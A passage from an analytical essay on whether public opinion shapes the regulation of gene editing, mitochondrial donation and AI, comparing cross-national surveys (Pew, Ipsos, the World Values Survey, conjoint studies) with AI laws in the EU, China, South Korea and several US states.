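Even so, Japan was slow to pass a law. A government panel called for discussion of one in 2019, after the births in China, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Ban on Gene-Edited Babies* (2025). The existing guidelines prohibited putting an edited embryo in a womb but carried no penalties. Parliament passed a law on 17 July 2026, with up to ten years in prison for offenders, as Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* reports. The law still allows basic research. In Pew's survey, the Japanese had been the least willing to accept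 editing either to treat disease or to raise intelligence, so the new law fits the attitude theory. But India, whose public was the most accepting on two of the three measures in the table, also had a guideline against edited pregnancies when Japan did.

Governments found it easy to ban a use of gene editing that many people say they would accept, because the public paid little attention to the issue. In an October 2025 survey of 2,517 Americans, 48% at least somewhat agreed that humanity should not have the power to make heritable edits (Renner, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Human Gene Editing*). But "neither agree nor disagree" was the most common answer to every moral statement about these edits. People also seemed content to leave the subject to specialists, since 61% thought it very or extremely important to involve university scientists in developing the technology,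 while 20% thought the same of elected officials.

A change of rules can get little attention, as it did in South Africa. In May 2024, the country's health research ethics council issued guidelines with a new section on heritable editing. In October, Baylis and Hasson (2024) pointed out in *South Africa amended its research guidelines* that the country appeared to be the first to explicitly permit it. They had found no media coverage of the change before then, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *South Africa Does Not Allow Heritable Human Genome Editing*.

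The council replied that the National Health Act still prohibited the practice (Daily Maverick, 2024), but the Act's wording is ambiguous. It forbids manipulating genetic material to achieve "the reproduction of a human being", which Soni explains could mean any human reproduction or only cloning. After specialists objected at a meeting in December 2024, the council withdrew the section and promised wider consultation. A small group of experts had prompted both the change and its reversal, and voters were barely involved.

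Finally, no large industry stood to lose from a ban. Seed companies and electricity firms had products to defend, but nobody was selling edited pregnancies. A few start-ups are now looking for permissive countries, however. Embryo testing also reduces demand for editing because it already lets most couples who carry a genetic disease have a healthy child who is genetically theirs, so few families have a pressing reason to lobby for it.

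### Mitochondrial donation

Countries did diverge on mitochondrial donation, a related technique for which families lobbied hard. Mitochondria supply most of a cell's energy and carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe or fatal disease. To prevent this, doctors move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg, or from an embryo, into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The resulting child has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's DNA on to her own children. The technique therefore makes a heritable change, though it replaces DNA instead of editing it.

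Britain's House of Commons voted 382 to 128 in February 2015 to permit mitochondrial donation to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. Australia passed a law in 2022 that allows it in stages, starting with research and a clinical trial. Since December 2015, by contrast, the US Congress has included a clause in its yearly spending laws that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial in which researchers intentionally create or modify an embryo "to include a heritable genetic modification". The FDA must legally treat any such application as not received.

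If attitudes explained the difference, Americans would be the most cautious of the three publics. Pew didn't ask about mitochondrial donation, but its other questions give a rough idea of attitudes toward it.

| Percentage who called it appropriate, 2019–20 | United Kingdom | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing to treat a baby's disease | 75% | 75% | 66% |
| Editing to reduce later risk of disease | 69% | 67% | 57% |
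| Research to help women get pregnant | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| Editing to raise intelligence | 12% | 11% | 17% |

The two questions about disease are the closest to the purpose of mitochondrial donation, and the answers to them rank the countries in the order the theory predicts. This is weak support, because with three countries, the one with the ban would come last by chance a third of the time. The British and American decisions also came years before the survey, so people in Britain may have grown more accepting because their parliament had approved a similar technique. Two-thirds of Americans accepted editing to treat disease, which hardly suggests public pressure for a ban. Spain, Italy and France all scored higher than Britain on that question but had not passed a law like Britain's.

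The way each country makes decisions explains more. Britain already had a fertility regulator, which grew out of the Warnock committee's work, and a 2008 law let ministers allow the technique with parliament's approval. Scientific reviews and public consultations followed, and the Progress Educational Trust and patient groups campaigned for the change. The government went ahead even though more people opposed than supported the draft rules in its 2014 consultation; such consultations attract people with strong views. Members of parliament then voted according to conscience instead of party instructions. Australia studied the British system and also held a conscience vote, on a bill that supporters called Maeve's Law after a girl with mitochondrial disease.

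American supporters never got a separate vote on the clause, which was a few lines in a spending bill that Congress had to pass to keep the government running. In February 2016, two months after the bill became law, an expert panel consulted by the FDA concluded that cautious trials could be ethical, at first using only male embryos so that the change would not pass to later generations, but the FDA could not act on the advice. A House subcommittee dropped the clause in 2019, and the full committee restored it within weeks. The long American fight over embryo research gave opponents a reason to defend the clause, and because Congress renews it within a much larger bill, they have not had to show that most voters agree with them.

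## What national publics think about AI, and whether old attitudes carry over

Most polls on GM crops and edited embryos came too late or too seldom to show whether opinion influenced the rules. Pollsters began earlier with AI. Several surveys since 2022 cover dozens of countries, and in a 2019–20 survey the same people answered questions about AI, nuclear power, GM food and gene editing. These surveys make it possible to check whether publics that are wary of AI were also wary of earlier technologies.

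### What the large surveys ask

In the first half of 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. A median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. The middle group is hard to interpret, because someone who answers "equally" may have strong hopes and fears or may hardly care.

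The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more countries, questioning 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) describes the survey's three main measures. Acceptance is a single question about how far people accept or approve of AI use. Perceived trustworthiness combines nine questions about whether AI systems work well and are safe. Trust combines seven questions, mostly about what people would be willing to do, such as rely on an AI system's output or give it personal information. A person could think AI is accurate and still refuse to show it their medical records.

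Ipsos has run its AI Monitor survey every year since 2022. Respondents say whether they agree with statements about products and services that use AI, for instance that these make them nervous or that they have more benefits than drawbacks. The 2025 edition covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries, and the 2026 edition covered 32 countries. Stanford HAI's comparison of the 2025 results with earlier years shows that the average share who felt nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2025, while the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% to 59%. The list of countries changed, which may account for part of both rises. Still, worry and expected benefit can evidently grow together, so neither can be used to measure the other.

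The World Values Survey, an academic project that compares values across countries, asks people whether AI is good or bad for humanity. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyses answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, where interviewing began in 2024 or 2025. About 12% had never heard of AI. Of those who took a side, 57% thought AI was good for humanity.

### How the rankings change with the question

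The next table shows which publics ranked first and last on five questions. The first two questions are from Pew Research Center, and the other three are from Ipsos polls that Stanford HAI reports.

| Question | Most favourable to AI or its regulators | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned about AI in daily life? | South Korea (16% are) | United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil, Greece (about half are) |
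| Trust your own country to regulate AI effectively? | India (89% do) | Greece (22% do) |
| Trust your own government to regulate AI responsibly? | Singapore (81% do) | United States (31% do) |
| Will AI create more jobs than it eliminates? | Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, UAE, South Korea, India (over 60% say yes) | Canada (68% say no), United States (67% say no) |
| Should advancing science and medicine come before protecting industries through regulation? | Nigeria (71% say yes) | India (46% say yes) |

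India ranks near the top on jobs and first on trust in its own regulators, but last on putting science before regulation. Between 2024 and 2025, nervousness about AI rose 14 points in India, the most of any country Ipsos surveyed, while excitement rose only two. Someone could cite survey results to describe Indians as either confident or cautious about AI.

Answers to the last question in the table also contradict the usual picture of Europeans as more cautious than Americans. In France 65% put science first, and in Germany 63%, compared with 53% in the United States. But respondents had to choose between medical progress and protecting industries. Those who chose regulation may have been thinking of jobs, and their answers are weak evidence of whether they want rules for dangerous models.

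A country's rank also depends on which other countries the pollster includes. Americans came last on trust in their own government in the Ipsos poll, which did not cover Greece. In Pew's survey, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI, twice the share of Greeks who trusted theirs.

Who is surveyed within a country can matter even more. In the Melbourne survey, which was conducted online, over 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in Europe and North America. Pew interviewed Indians face to face and found that only 14% of adults there had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with around half in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. Employees aren't the whole population, and people can use a technology they have heard little about, but the online survey probably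 missed much of India. Stanford HAI warns that the survey's Nigerian sample was disproportionately urban and well educated. It also notes that across whole populations, AI use is higher in richer countries, the opposite of the Melbourne pattern. The Melbourne survey reports that the differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education, but no adjustment can recover the views of people who never go online.

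In surveys with quite different methods, people in much of East and Southeast Asia view AI more favourably than people in Europe and North America. The pattern was already present in 2019–20, when a median of about two-thirds in the Asia-Pacific publics called AI a good thing for society, compared with 47% in Europe (Funk, Tyson and colleagues, 2020, *Science and Scientists Held in High Esteem Across Global Publics*). Wealth alone does not explain the pattern. Singapore, South Korea and Japan are rich and favourable, while Brazil is much poorer and, in Pew's 2025 survey, among the most worried.

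### Democracy, wealth and education

Kiss and Rosa-García compared each country's average answers in the Melbourne survey with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10. More democratic countries scored lower on acceptance, perceived trustworthiness and trust. The link shrank by 60–75% once they controlled for age, sex, education, national income and knowledge of AI. With those controls, a country five points higher on the index, roughly the gap between a partly authoritarian regime and a full democracy, scored about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on scales from 1 to 7, and the difference in trust was no longer distinguishable from chance.

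The finding held without China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, which looked like outliers. It also held with democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, so AI's own effects on politics are unlikely to have produced it. The main weakness is the small number of countries. The fullest model uses eleven country characteristics to explain 47 country averages, so a few unusual countries can shift any one estimate.

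Nobody has established why democracy and acceptance of AI are linked. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live with opaque decisions by officials may mind opaque decisions by machines less, or may be more used to deferring to authority. Howell (2025), in *WEIRD?*, mentions almost the opposite idea, that people who deal with corrupt or inconsistent officials might prefer an algorithm. Another possibility is that people in authoritarian countries hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. These explanations have different implications for regulation. For example, if people welcome AI because they distrust officials, they may not want those officials to regulate it.

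In Howell's analysis of 31 countries, people in countries with higher average education and income said they understood AI less, were less willing to trust it and expected smaller changes from it. Within countries, however, Funk and colleagues found that better-educated people were generally more positive about AI than their compatriots. In Australia, for example, 59% of people with more education thought AI had been good for society, compared with 42% of those with less. So education may make an individual keener on AI even though people in well-educated countries are, on average, less keen.

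### Optimism about science

Flanders and Nungsari found a similar reversal. They trained a machine-learning model to predict whether people would call AI good or bad from their other answers in the World Values Survey. Given one person who called AI good and one who called it bad, the model correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful question was whether science and technology make the world better or worse. Leaving it out lowered the model's success rate only to about 75%, because other answers carry some of the same information. In separate models for each country, this question ranked among the ten most useful in all 24 countries, at least in some runs, and no other question did so nearly as consistently.

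The model was less accurate when it was trained on 23 countries and tested on the remaining one. It ranked people correctly about 65% of the time on average, and less than 55% of the time in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco. Flanders and Nungsari sorted their sample into three groups of countries, and these four formed the group least optimistic about science. Yet this group had the highest approval of AI, at 66% of those who took a side. The figure was 61% in a more secular group that included Japan, Sweden and the United States, and 57% in a mixed group that included Colombia, Kenya and Pakistan. Optimism about science therefore helps predict which people in a country will like AI, but it doesn't explain which group of countries likes AI most.

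These figures need some care because they leave out people who had never heard of AI or gave no opinion, and there were many of them in Egypt and Indonesia. They also don't fully match the results on democracy, since the more secular group, which contains most of the rich democracies, was more favourable than the mixed group.

To see how far values divide people over AI, Flanders and Nungsari also sorted respondents into eleven profiles by their values and social position, without using their answers on AI. Approval ranged from 49% among one group of religious traditionalists to 62% among one group of secular individualists. Differences between the profiles accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in people's answers on AI, and every profile had many people on both sides.

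Flanders and Nungsari conclude that national averages are a poor guide to how people will respond to AI, because each country contains several of these profiles. The 0.7% figure comes from comparing profiles, though, and does not measure how much of the variation lies between countries. Their conclusion is still sensible where an average is near 50%. If 55% of people approve of AI in one country and 45% in another, the two countries have mostly the same mixture of opinions, even though only the first has a majority that approves.

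### Fear of the unknown

Another possible explanation is a lasting cultural trait. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on "uncertainty avoidance", meaning how threatened people feel by ambiguous or unfamiliar situations. In *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024) combined his scores with the answers of 7,855 people in ten European countries to a Eurobarometer survey from November 2019. The countries' scores ranged from 23 out of 100 in Denmark to 93 in Poland.

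In countries with higher scores, people were more likely to worry that nobody would be accountable for problems AI caused, or that it would be unclear who was responsible. People who worried about accountability were more likely to want government to step in, and those who worried about unclear responsibility were more likely to support government regulation, industry self-regulation, or both. Overall, 58% thought ethical AI required public policy, while 18% thought the industry could handle the matter itself.

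Each country has one uncertainty avoidance score, so the 7,855 people provide only ten cases for testing its effect. The analysis also controls for the type of media system, which puts the countries into five pairs, so the effect can be estimated only from differences within each pair. Ireland and Britain have the same score, Germany and Austria differ by five points, and Denmark and Sweden differ by six. Most of the remaining evidence comes from Poland and the Czech Republic, which are 19 points apart.

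If uncertainty avoidance reflects a general fear of the unfamiliar, it should also have predicted opposition to GM food. Across the eight of the ten countries included in the 1999 Eurobarometer poll on biotechnology, the correlation between the two is about 0.20, and it would need to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant. Denmark has the lowest uncertainty avoidance score, but its public was among the most hostile to GM food, and it later banned farmers from growing GM crops.

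### Does a country have one attitude to risky technology?

If old attitudes carried over, the same publics would be the most accepting on every question. The next table compares twelve countries. Higher numbers mean more acceptance in every column. The GM column is from the 1999 Eurobarometer poll and shows the share of the decided public that supported GM food, including those who thought it risky. The other columns are from Pew's 2019–20 survey, with the nuclear and AI figures as Funk and colleagues report them. A dash marks missing data.

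| Country | Support GM food, 1999 | Expand nuclear power | Edit a baby's genes to treat disease | AI good for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 41% | 54% | – | – |
| India | – | 49% | 74% | 67% |
| South Korea | – | 47% | – | 69% |
| United States | – | 44% | 66% | 47% |
| Australia | – | 40% | 75% | – |
| Netherlands | 75% | 38% | – | 48% |
| United Kingdom | 47% | 36% | 75% | – |
| Canada | – | 35% | 69% | 46% |
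| France | 35% | 30% | 78% | 37% |
| Japan | – | 24% | 57% | 65% |
| Germany | 49% | 21% | 70% | – |
| Spain | 70% | 16% | 88% | – |

Spaniards were the least willing to expand nuclear power and the most willing to accept gene editing. Swedes most favored nuclear power, although most Swedes with an opinion on GM food had opposed it. The Japanese liked AI far more than the French did, but were far less accepting of gene editing. Indians come closest to accepting all of these technologies, at least those for which there are figures.

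The correlation between support for nuclear power and acceptance of gene editing is −0.19 across the nine countries with figures for both. The correlation between support for nuclear power and approval of AI is 0.20 across eleven countries (the seven in the table with both figures, plus Brazil, Russia, Singapore and Taiwan). Neither result is distinguishable from zero. But with only eleven countries, the true correlation between attitudes to nuclear power and AI could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.71, so a moderate link remains possible.

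The questions also measure different kinds of attitude, which may explain some of the disagreement between columns. The nuclear power question is about a policy, the gene editing question is about whether something is appropriate, and the AI question is about people's overall verdict. A fairer test would use the same question for each technology. The survey did use a single question to measure views on the safety of several kinds of food, and GM food was rated poorly almost everywhere. A median of 48% called it unsafe, 13% called it safe, and 37% said they didn't know enough.

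Other answers in the same survey suggest that countries don't have one general attitude toward risky technology. Half or more of people in Japan, South Korea and Singapore rated the risk of side effects from childhood vaccines as medium or high, though these publics were among the most favourable to AI. In Brazil, 53% thought AI had been good for society, but only 29% thought so of robots that automate jobs. Since Brazilians' views of two related technologies differ this much, their views on nuclear reactors are unlikely to determine what they think of AI. Dreksler and colleagues likewise found that support for AI varies widely with the task.

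Individuals seem to have somewhat consistent attitudes toward different technologies. Funk and colleagues found that men were generally more accepting than women of nuclear power, GM food and AI. Swedish men were 31 points more likely than Swedish women to favour more nuclear power, and Japanese men were 17 points more likely than Japanese women to approve of AI. But most countries have similar proportions of men and women, so this pattern explains little of the difference between countries. Differences in national averages are more likely to reflect events that happened in one country and not in another. For example, the Fukushima accident could easily explain Japan's low support for nuclear power, even if the Japanese have no general fear of technology.

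### A count of 100 risks

Similar doubts apply to the idea that European governments are generally more cautious than the American one. GM crops fit that idea well, which is one reason people remember them. To avoid relying on memorable cases, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, collected lists of risks from the research literature. They merged duplicates, which left 2,878 distinct risks, and drew 100 at random. The sample ranged from transport and medicines to crime and dangers at work.

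Two researchers independently judged whether Europe or the United States had stricter rules on each risk in every year from 1970 to 2004. They gave +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers couldn't tell. They then agreed on a joint score and gave less weight to judgments they felt unsure about. Over the whole period, the average was close to zero, slightly positive with the weights and slightly negative without them.

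Europe became a little stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, as Vogel argues. Between the first five years and the last five, the average rose by 0.06 with the weights and 0.12 without them. A rise of 0.12 is equivalent to European rules overtaking American rules in strictness on six of the 100 risks. Chance could explain a shift this small.

Hammitt and colleagues compared individual risks and found that by the end of the period Europe was stricter on 25 and the United States on 21. The two were level on 42, including 12 for which the researchers found no rules on either side. The other 12 had gone back and forth or changed in a more complicated way. Always guessing that Europe was stricter would have been right for 25 of the 46 risks on which one side ended up stricter.

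Counting unclear cases as ties favours a finding of no difference. The researchers looked at EU rules and also tried to find the most cautious European country on each risk, which may favour finding a difference. They also looked for stricter rules in individual American states. The scores cover rules as written but not enforcement. They treat all risks alike, so a large difference over a major danger counts for no more than a small difference over a minor one.

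That last choice matters most for AI. Voters never hear about most of the 2,878 risks, and public opinion is most likely to affect policy on prominent ones. A defender of Vogel could therefore argue that well-known disputes, like those over GM crops or chemicals, are a better guide to AI than a random draw. But disputes often become well known because Europe and the United States disagree, so a list of famous cases will contain too many disagreements. It may also contain too many cases in which Europe was stricter, if those are the ones that led to trade disputes.

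Wiener, Hammitt and others later edited a book that combined the count with case studies. In *The Reality of Precaution*, Fabry and Garbasso (2014) summarise the book as finding that neither side is more precautionary in general and that each occasionally applies precaution to selected risks. None of this measures public opinion. But if Europeans were generally cautious and governments reliably turned that caution into law, Europe should have been stricter on more than four extra risks out of 100.

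### Forecasting from old technologies

The dispute over GM crops was a poor guide to opinion on AI. It suggested that Americans would be keener than Europeans, but in 2019–20, 47% of Americans thought AI had been good for society, exactly the European median, and by 2025 the American public was among the most worried in the world. Earlier opinion on AI itself was a better guide, though an imperfect one. South Koreans were among the most favourable in 2019–20 and the least worried in 2025, but Brazilians went from a small majority in favour to being among the most worried.

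Predicting AI rules from attitudes to an older technology is harder still, because those attitudes have to predict attitudes to AI, which in turn have to predict the rules. Suppose the first correlation is 0.20, as it was for nuclear power, and the second is 0.60, which would be generous. If old attitudes are related to AI rules only through attitudes to AI, the correlation between old attitudes and AI rules is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. Old attitudes would then account for about 1.4% of the variation in countries' AI rules.

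Past laws on older technologies, rather than past surveys, could still help forecast AI rules, because a country's legislative habits could persist whatever the public thinks. The EU, for example, wrote a law that covered all genetically engineered organisms and later wrote one that covers many uses of AI. But Hammitt and colleagues' count suggests that forecasters relying on such habits should make only modest claims about how strict the rules will be. For studying the influence of public opinion, comparing AI rules with what people now think about AI is more promising than using their attitudes toward older technologies.

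## Whether AI rules follow national opinion

Comparing AI rules with current opinion on AI first requires a list of the rules. Few governments have passed a single law covering AI as a whole, and the best-known one, the EU's, will not fully apply until 2028.

### AI rules in late 2026

| Place | Main AI-specific rules | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Bans on some uses, duties for developers of general-purpose models, heavier duties for "high-risk" systems | In stages, 2025 to 2028 |
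| South Korea | Labels on AI-generated content, duties for "high-impact" uses and for the largest models | January 2026 |
| Japan | A law to promote AI, which expects companies to cooperate with the government but sets no fines | 2025 |
| China | Separate rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots, with checks before many public launches | 2022 onwards |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law; existing regulators apply existing laws | – |
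| United States (federal) | No general AI law; the government asks developers for access before release | – |
| California | Frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | January 2026 |
| New York | Similar duties, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

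The EU's AI Act bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. These bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. Most of the detailed requirements concern high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU published an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, that postponed them. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The delay is meant to give the EU time to finish the technical standards.

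The amendment also added new bans and expanded the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The EU would therefore score about as high for strictness as before if judged on the text of the law, but much lower if judged only on the duties companies already have to meet.

South Korea's law is broad, but its maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. China has no single AI law, but companies usually have to pass a security assessment and register the model before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. This is closer to licensing than anything the EU requires for an ordinary chatbot. Chinese rules also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so some of their strictness protects the government more than the public.

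American state laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), states like California are, in practice, starting to set national standards.

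Colorado passed a broader law aimed at discrimination by automated systems in 2024. The AI company xAI sued, the federal Justice Department backed the suit, and state legislators passed a replacement. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours less regulation, reported in June that the governor was expected to sign it.

### Nervous publics and comprehensive laws

The 2026 Ipsos survey covered ten countries bound by the AI Act. It also covered the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, none of which had a comprehensive AI law at the start of that year. Canada's bill had lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended, and Australia's government had dropped its plan for mandatory safeguards in December 2025. The table's averages give each country equal weight, regardless of population.

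| Statement about products and services that use AI | Ten EU countries | Five countries without a comprehensive law |
|---|---|---|
| They make me nervous | 48.7% | 65.0% |
| They have more benefits than drawbacks | 45.2% | 39.8% |

People in the EU countries are less nervous than people in the other group, by 16.3 points, and more likely to see a net benefit, by 5.4 points. If worried publics got stricter laws, we would expect both differences to go the other way.

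The evidence is weaker than a sample of fifteen countries suggests, because the ten EU members share one law, which leaves only six legislatures to compare. Even if opinion and law were unrelated, the EU would have a one-in-six chance of being the least nervous of the six.

The AI Act may also have calmed people, so Europeans could have been the more nervous group before it existed. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Ipsos already found in 2023, the year before the EU adopted the Act, that nervousness was highest in mainly English-speaking countries. Language could be part of the reason, if people agree more readily with "nervous" than with its translations. The question about benefits and drawbacks avoids that word, and the gap on it is only a third as large. That smaller gap is also less reliable, because Germany's answer fell by 12 points in a single year and five swings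 of that size in the same direction would close it.

Asking people whether they want more regulation would not show whether AI rules follow national opinion, since Europeans may ask for less simply because they already have more (the thermostat problem).

Even with these weaknesses, the comparison is evidence against the claim that countries with the most worried publics pass the broadest AI laws. South Korea is further evidence against it, because it has one of the few comprehensive AI laws but its public was the least worried of the 25 that Pew surveyed in 2025. The comparison can't show whether opinion influences policy within a country. Worried Americans, for example, could be pushing Congress toward a law that it has not yet passed.

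### What rules people say they want

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They asked about rules for AI instead of nervousness about it. The survey included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random.

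Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from either government or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the difference in how often respondents chose proposals with and without a feature shows how much that feature mattered to them.

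People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. They also preferred government to technology firms and international rules to national ones, but by only about three points each. The safety preference was similar for all three uses of AI. Respondents had no clear preference between government and firms for the workplace, and their preference for international rules was strongest for warfare.

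The next table shows the results by country. The second column gives the average answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, to whether AI requires regulation. The remaining columns show how many percentage points more often people chose a proposal with the first feature than with the second. Parentheses mark differences that chance could explain.

| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
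|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 | (0.4) |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | (−3.0) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 4.77 | (3.0) | (1.6) | 5.4 |
| China | 5.59 | (1.3) | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Of the seven countries surveyed, only Germany and China had broad, binding AI rules at the time. Germany ranks second and China last on the preference for safety, while China ranks first and Germany fourth on general support for regulation. Both rank at the top only on the preference for government over firms, as we would expect if law followed opinion.

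That last match is interesting but weak. Two given countries would take the top two places out of seven by chance one time in 21, but at least one of the four columns would show this pattern about 18% of the time if the columns were unrelated to each other and to the law. Germany is also only half a point ahead of Britain, well within sampling error. And people who already live under government rules may just be used to them.

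Lundgren and Tallberg compare public preferences on AI regulation with the major powers' approaches. They describe the EU's approach as safety-first, government-led and international, and the American approach as innovation-first, company-led and national. They conclude that the EU's model fits these preferences best and the American model fits them least, including among Americans.

Added together, the estimated effects for each country imply that Americans would choose a proposal with all three features of the American model about 40% of the time, and one with all three features of the EU model about 60% of the time. Germans and Britons would each choose the EU-style proposal about 65% of the time. Its lowest figure is 54%, in China. Because all seven publics favor the EU-style proposal, that preference can't explain why only one of them lives under such a law.

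China's policy comes close to what Chinese respondents say they want, although the overall comparison suggests a wider gap. Chinese respondents prefer national rules, as their government does. Lundgren and Tallberg count the government's preference as a departure from what people want, but this is true of respondents in most of the countries, not in China. Chinese respondents would choose a government-led, national, innovation-first proposal about 57% of the time, and the same proposal with safety first about 58%. Some of them may have been reluctant to contradict their government in a survey.

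Sorting whole countries into three either-or categories also loses detail. The AI Act is supposed to promote innovation as well as safety, and the EU has since postponed many of the Act's requirements. American policy has changed too. The proposals included no trade-offs, so respondents could choose safety without giving up a cheaper product or a faster medical discovery. Only 61% of respondents passed an attention check, though the results barely changed when Lundgren and Tallberg left out the rest. In India, some of the few respondents with little education were each given as much weight as seventeen ordinary respondents.

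Respondents who saw AI as a risk preferred safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made little difference. The gap between social groups was larger. Among people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs, the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker than among people with none of these advantages. If politicians mostly hear from the advantaged group, they may underestimate how much the wider public cares about safety. But this group's preference for government over company rules was 8.6 points stronger, so its influence would be unlikely to make politicians leave all regulation to the industry.

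An earlier conjoint study, Ehret's *Public preferences for governing AI technology* (2022), varied the features of AI systems instead of the features of rules. It surveyed people in Germany, Britain, India, Chile and China to find out when they wanted to restrict or prohibit a system, given its economic effects and ethical matters such as privacy and discrimination. Economic and ethical features both had strong effects, but their relative importance varied considerably by country.

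The two studies are fairly consistent. Lundgren and Tallberg cite Ehret when they suggest that the weak safety preference in India and China may come from the greater weight people there give to economic growth. Ehret's design also shows that whether people want a rule depends on what the AI system does, which Lundgren and Tallberg's design can't show. Someone may want a ban on one system and no rules for another, so a single national figure for "support for AI regulation" averages over cases that a legislature would treat separately.

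Neither study tests whether public opinion shapes AI law. Nobody appears to have published a regression analysis that scores many countries' AI rules and tests whether public attitudes predict the scores after accounting for wealth and other differences. Such an analysis would be difficult because there are few independent legislatures to compare, and each added control, such as national income or the size of the AI industry, would make a real effect harder to detect.

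### Where opinion came first

The timing of the EU's AI Act is at least consistent with public opinion influencing law. Most respondents in the 2019 Eurobarometer survey thought that ethical AI required public policy, and the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. National governments' representatives endorsed the final text unanimously in February 2024. But this is a poor test of whether national attitudes predict regulation, because governments did not differ as they did in their votes on GM crops.

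American states look like a better test, because they share a federal government, a language and most of their media, and each can write its own AI law. The most revealing case is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In late August, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, found that 70% of Californians supported the bill and 13% opposed it. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against. The two polls described the bill very differently, and few respondents probably knew much about it beforehand.

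Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and a year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter law that relies on disclosure. If the first poll is more accurate, most Californians got some of what they wanted, after a delay. New York's governor likewise signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. In both states, public support was compatible with either version of the rules, so it does not explain why the lighter one became law.

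Opinion is also a poor explanation for which states acted. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois when these laws passed. They had such control in only about 15 of the 50 states in 2025. If party made no difference, three states picked at random would all come from that group about 2% of the time.

Yet Democratic and Republican voters mostly agree on the principle. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. That nine-point gap is too small to explain such a one-sided set of states. Party control probably mattered more, although the three are also among the six most populous states, and large states have more staff to write complicated laws. The Republican states of Utah and Texas have also passed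 AI laws, but these deal mostly with how people use AI and not with frontier developers.

States have kept the power to regulate AI largely because Congress refused to take it away. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, failed that December, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). These outcomes are consistent with the polls, but also with the interests of state politicians. Many from both parties had objected, and a ban would have reduced their authority whatever voters thought about AI.

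### The turn in Washington

US federal policy on AI has recently moved against public opinion. In December 2025, Americans surveyed by Lundgren and Tallberg preferred safety and government oversight. That same month, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states with AI laws it considered onerous. The effort later stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override the state laws instead.

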